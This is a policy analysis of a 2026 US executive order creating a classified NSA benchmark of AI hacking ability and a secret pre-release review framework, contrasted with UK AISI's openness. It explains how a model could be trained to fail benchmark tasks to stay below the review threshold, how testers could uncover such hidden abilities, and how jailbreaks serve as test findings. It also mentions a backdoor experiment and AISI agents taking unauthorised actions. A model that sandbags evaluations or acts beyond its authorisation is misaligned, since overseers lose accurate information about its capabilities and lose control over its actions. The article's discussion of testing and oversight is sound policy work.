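On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to produce a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

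Under the framework:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen essential infrastructure.

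The 30 days end when the partners get the model rather than at general release, so the government could have it for well over a month before the public does. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

The benchmark measures how well a model can attack computers, not how well it resists attack. A model that can break into a company network would score highly even if a malicious email could hijack it, while a weak model would score badly even if nobody could jailbreak it. The label "covered frontier model" therefore does not indicate how secure a model is. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack, which fits a benchmark of offensive ability.

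The order still matters for adversarial attacks because it gives an intelligence agency early access to models, and the agency may learn their weaknesses. To measure a model's hacking ability, testers have to get past its refusals or obtain a version without them. CAISI said in May that developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. If the NSA gets only the ordinary version, its testers will need jailbreaks, and each one that works is a flaw they could report to the developer or keep secret.

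The order calls for rules on confidentiality, use and nondisclosure, but leaves the details to the framework. Those rules might require the NSA to report every flaw it finds and forbid it from exploiting any, or they might not cover reporting or exploitation. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a flaw found in a submitted model would go through the equities process.

The NSA also wants to use these models as tools. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that the agency was experimenting with versions of Anthropic's Mythos. Current and former officials said that it was using them to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well Mythos could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. If so, the agency that decides which models are dangerous also has its own uses for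 them, which is a good reason for someone else to check its decisions, even if those decisions are right.

### From public reports to a secret framework

On May 5, CAISI announced that Microsoft, Google and xAI had agreed to give it early access to their models. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. That month the Washington Post reported that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should test models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

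The security officials seem to have won. On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the new order, though it could continue testing models internally. White House officials had also told it to take down the May announcement. The story, which Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on anonymous sources, and the White House statement it quotes neither confirms nor denies the request.

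For people defending models against attack, this halt was a bigger loss than the secrecy of a hacking benchmark, because CAISI's reports had included figures on how often hijacking and jailbreak attempts succeeded against particular models. A company could use those figures to choose a model. Senator Ted Budd made a similar point about the reports on DeepSeek. In the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

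The halt was not total, since CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 is dated July 8. One report doesn't establish that the government has a policy of publishing only tests of foreign models, but under such a policy, customers of American developers would have no official check on the products they use most.

The White House said it had finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. Three days later, officials told a small group of companies that the White House would not publish it. NSPM-11 had expressly ordered a classified annex. By contrast, Executive Order 14409 calls for a classified benchmarking process but doesn't specify whether to release the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

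Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry concern that companies outside the meeting would not join the voluntary framework because they knew too little about its rules. The officials said they would hold a public event to promote the framework. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, so the companies that had read the rules were the big ones.

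The White House told major developers that the scheme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download. This is a strange gap, because review before release seems to matter most for open models. A developer can restrict a closed model after release but can't recall weights that people have already copied.

On August 27 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at a conference near Washington, "We want access to all the models." He didn't say which companies were talking to the agency or whether any had given it an unreleased model. Defense One notes that "access" could mean several things, and what the NSA could learn depends on which kind it has. If the NSA used a model through a company's service, the company could see the agency's questions and might notice an attempted jailbreak. If the NSA ran a copy on a government network, its analysts could try thousands of attacks without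 the company knowing.

### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records, and sued four government bodies for it on September 1. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and who can use them, without any legislation. Although the order rules out compulsory approval, the Commerce Department had already used export controls to block two of Anthropic's models, so a developer might reasonably doubt that it could refuse a voluntary review without consequences.

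A White House spokesperson said that material being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

The government agreed in September to a narrower request, but then declined to produce the main documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Its letter of October 30 came with an index describing each record it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the contents:

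| Withheld records | Pages | Government's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileged internal advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | Privileged internal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

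The letter claimed that releasing classified material "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security", and that no part of any record could be separated and released. The second claim is hard to accept for all seven pages of the framework, because the order had already made public the scheme's purpose, the 30-day period and the role of trusted partners.

The national security exemption applies only to classified records. The spokesperson's remark in September suggests at least some of the material was unclassified then. Officials may have classified the framework later, or the remark may have been about something else. A judge could read the pages in private and order their release, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling.

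The messages listed in the index named partners cleared for early access to a "covered model", and the first dates from five weeks before the framework. The government therefore seems to have been running part of the scheme by late June and to have treated at least one model as covered. Officials had not said this publicly. The messages don't prove that the NSA had tested that model on the benchmark, which may not have existed yet.

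### The testing centre since November

The government hired a director for CAISI (now called CAISSI) in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months, according to a November 8 Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

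Critics told the AP that the reported move towards the White House could lead officials to alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but the public would have trouble noticing altered findings because it no longer sees the reports.

The centre still publishes some work on methods. On November 24 it asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) gives the public until February 22 to respond. Officials evidently think some testing methods are safe to publish even while the results of particular tests remain secret.

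Outside auditors could eventually supply some of the missing information. Six companies that signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September agreed on December 3 to hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to aim to have a board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists these dates but none for publishing the auditors' findings, and the auditors will work for the companies they examine.

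### The case for secrecy

A test stops working if developers can train on its questions. Suppose the secret benchmark has 200 hacking tasks, and a model is covered if it completes at least 60% of them. A new model can complete 140, or 70%. To avoid the review, its developer trains it to fail 30 of those tasks. The score falls to 110, or 55%, so the model is no longer covered, even though its ability to do any other hacking task is unchanged.

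Developers want a high score on a test of safeguards, and publishing the test can inflate that score. If a filter stops 60% of jailbreaks and the developer then trains it on the 200 in a published test, it might stop all 200 but still miss 40% of new ones. This can also happen by accident, because test questions on the web can end up in training data.

Publishing the benchmark's tasks could also help hostile states. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, opposes much of the scheme but acknowledges that a classified benchmark prevents adversaries from learning which exploits the government can and can't detect. If the tasks included many attacks on banks and none on water pumps, an attacker might guess that the government couldn't detect attacks on pumps. Some tasks might also reveal software flaws that nobody has fixed.

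Results can also help attackers choose targets. A report that one unreleased model is far better than the rest at finding software flaws would show thieves whose weights to steal. A report that an email assistant follows most hidden instructions would show criminals which customers to target. Even the names of trusted partners could help attackers, because a small bank with early access might be easier to break into than the developer.

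Developers also have commercial secrets to protect. They might not submit unfinished models if the government could publish embarrassing results before they could fix the problems.

These arguments support keeping particular details secret while they are useful to an attacker, but they give much less support for hiding the rules of the whole scheme. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* says officials should withhold information that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but that there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one.

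### The case for openness

When DARPA released GARD's testing tools in 2021, the programme's manager, Bruce Draper, compared the field with cryptography. Cryptographers publish their ciphers and let anyone try to break them, and Draper argued that this openness improves the technology. Users have more reason to trust a cipher that outsiders have failed to break for years than one that only its owner has examined.

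Cryptographers can publish their cipher designs because a good cipher remains secure even when an enemy knows everything about it except the key. A test can work the same way if its questions are kept secret, as the key is. For TrojAI, NIST published the rules and leaderboard but hid the test models.

The comparison with cryptography is limited because users can usually replace a broken cipher with another, while many weaknesses in trained models have no such remedy. Draper's argument therefore supports publishing methods and defences more strongly than it supports publishing every jailbreak.

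Openness also lets other people find mistakes in the test. Suppose a benchmark has 100 independent tasks and a threshold of 60%, and a model would complete 57% of such tasks in the long run. The model should fall below the threshold, but it has about a 31% chance of reaching it by luck. With 1,000 tasks, the chance is only about 3%. Anyone who knew the number of tasks could calculate this without seeing any of them. Under the present scheme, an outsider can't tell whether the NSA's decisions about models near the threshold are reliable or close to random.

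Secrecy also invites suspicion about the government's motives. The Homeland Security Newswire article points out that people could attribute a model's approval to cronyism or political standing, and could have the same doubts when the government judges a model unsafe. Those suspicions might be unfair, but officials who publish neither the criteria nor the results have no good way to answer them.

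Hickok's main complaint is about oversight. The order does not require unclassified summaries for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. She notes that even security staff at companies running essential infrastructure may not learn the test results, although they have to defend against the models. She also doubts that many foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI. Their distrust seems likely, since the NSA spies on some of them.

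The order does allow the agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". This could help a developer fix its own model, but the public would have to trust the agencies to judge what is appropriate. An unclassified summary would be a modest improvement. It could state how many models the NSA had tested, how many had crossed the threshold, and whether developers had repaired the flaws that testers found, none of which would help someone break into a computer.

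### Which parts need protection

The test tasks need the most protection, but testers can publish a sample and keep the rest secret. If a model completed 20% of the published tasks and 70% of similar secret ones, testers would have good reason to suspect that its developer had trained it to fail the published ones. Testers can also publish old tasks after replacing them, unless a task contains a software flaw that is still dangerous.

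The threshold is less sensitive than the test questions. A developer that knows the threshold but not the questions can score below it only by making the model less capable in general or by hiding what it can do. Making the model less capable is harmless, and testers can look for hidden abilities by briefly retraining the model on similar tasks to see whether they return. Publishing the threshold in words, such as "can break into a defended company network without help", would be safer still and would mean more to most readers than a percentage.

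Overall scores need protection only before a model's release, when they might attract thieves or damage a company that is still fixing the model. After release, developers often advertise the same abilities. Anthropic also said it was withholding the first Mythos model because of its hacking ability, so thieves would have learned little from a government score confirming this. Scores for individual kinds of attack are more sensitive, since they could reveal an unfixed weakness or a gap in the government's own defences.

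Testers can usually publish their methods safely, and a score means little to readers who don't know what access the testers had or whether they designed their attacks for that model. But if a new technique still works on many models, testers should give it to developers before publishing it.

By this standard, the order rightly classifies the benchmark's tasks. But the government has gone too far in withholding the entire framework, because its rules about who may take part and how long the NSA may keep a model are not test questions. The government may be justified in withholding the current trusted partners' names, though the reason it gave was that the names came from companies' confidential customer lists.

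### British practice

A government can publish its test findings without publishing the attacks, as Britain has done. The published figures on UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.5, for example, show a hospital choosing a model that experts broke the safeguards within hours, without revealing the jailbreak to criminals.

AISI can sometimes publish the attack as well, by choosing a harmless version. It and its partners could safely describe the 250-document backdoor experiment in detail because a backdoor that only produces gibberish is of little use to an attacker.

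AISI disclosed that its own agents took unauthorised actions during a test. An agency that classified all its testing could have kept such an incident secret.

| | US government in late 2026 | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and working attacks | Secret | Withheld while dangerous |
| Results for particular models | Mostly unpublished since June | Some published, by AISI or the developer |
| Methods | Some published by NIST | Some published |
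| Rules for government access | Secret | Agreements announced, with few details |

British openness is limited, since the public learns many of AISI's findings only from system cards, whose contents the developers choose. AISI also has no equivalent of the American threshold, so it does not face some of the hardest decisions about what to reveal.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the NSA's British counterparts said they could also use Mythos, through AISI. They might learn about its weaknesses this way, and the public cannot know what they do with that knowledge. But AISI did not have to stop publishing to give them access. The United States could copy the arrangement by letting the NSA keep its benchmark secret while CAISI reports how well the same models resist hijacking and jailbreaks.
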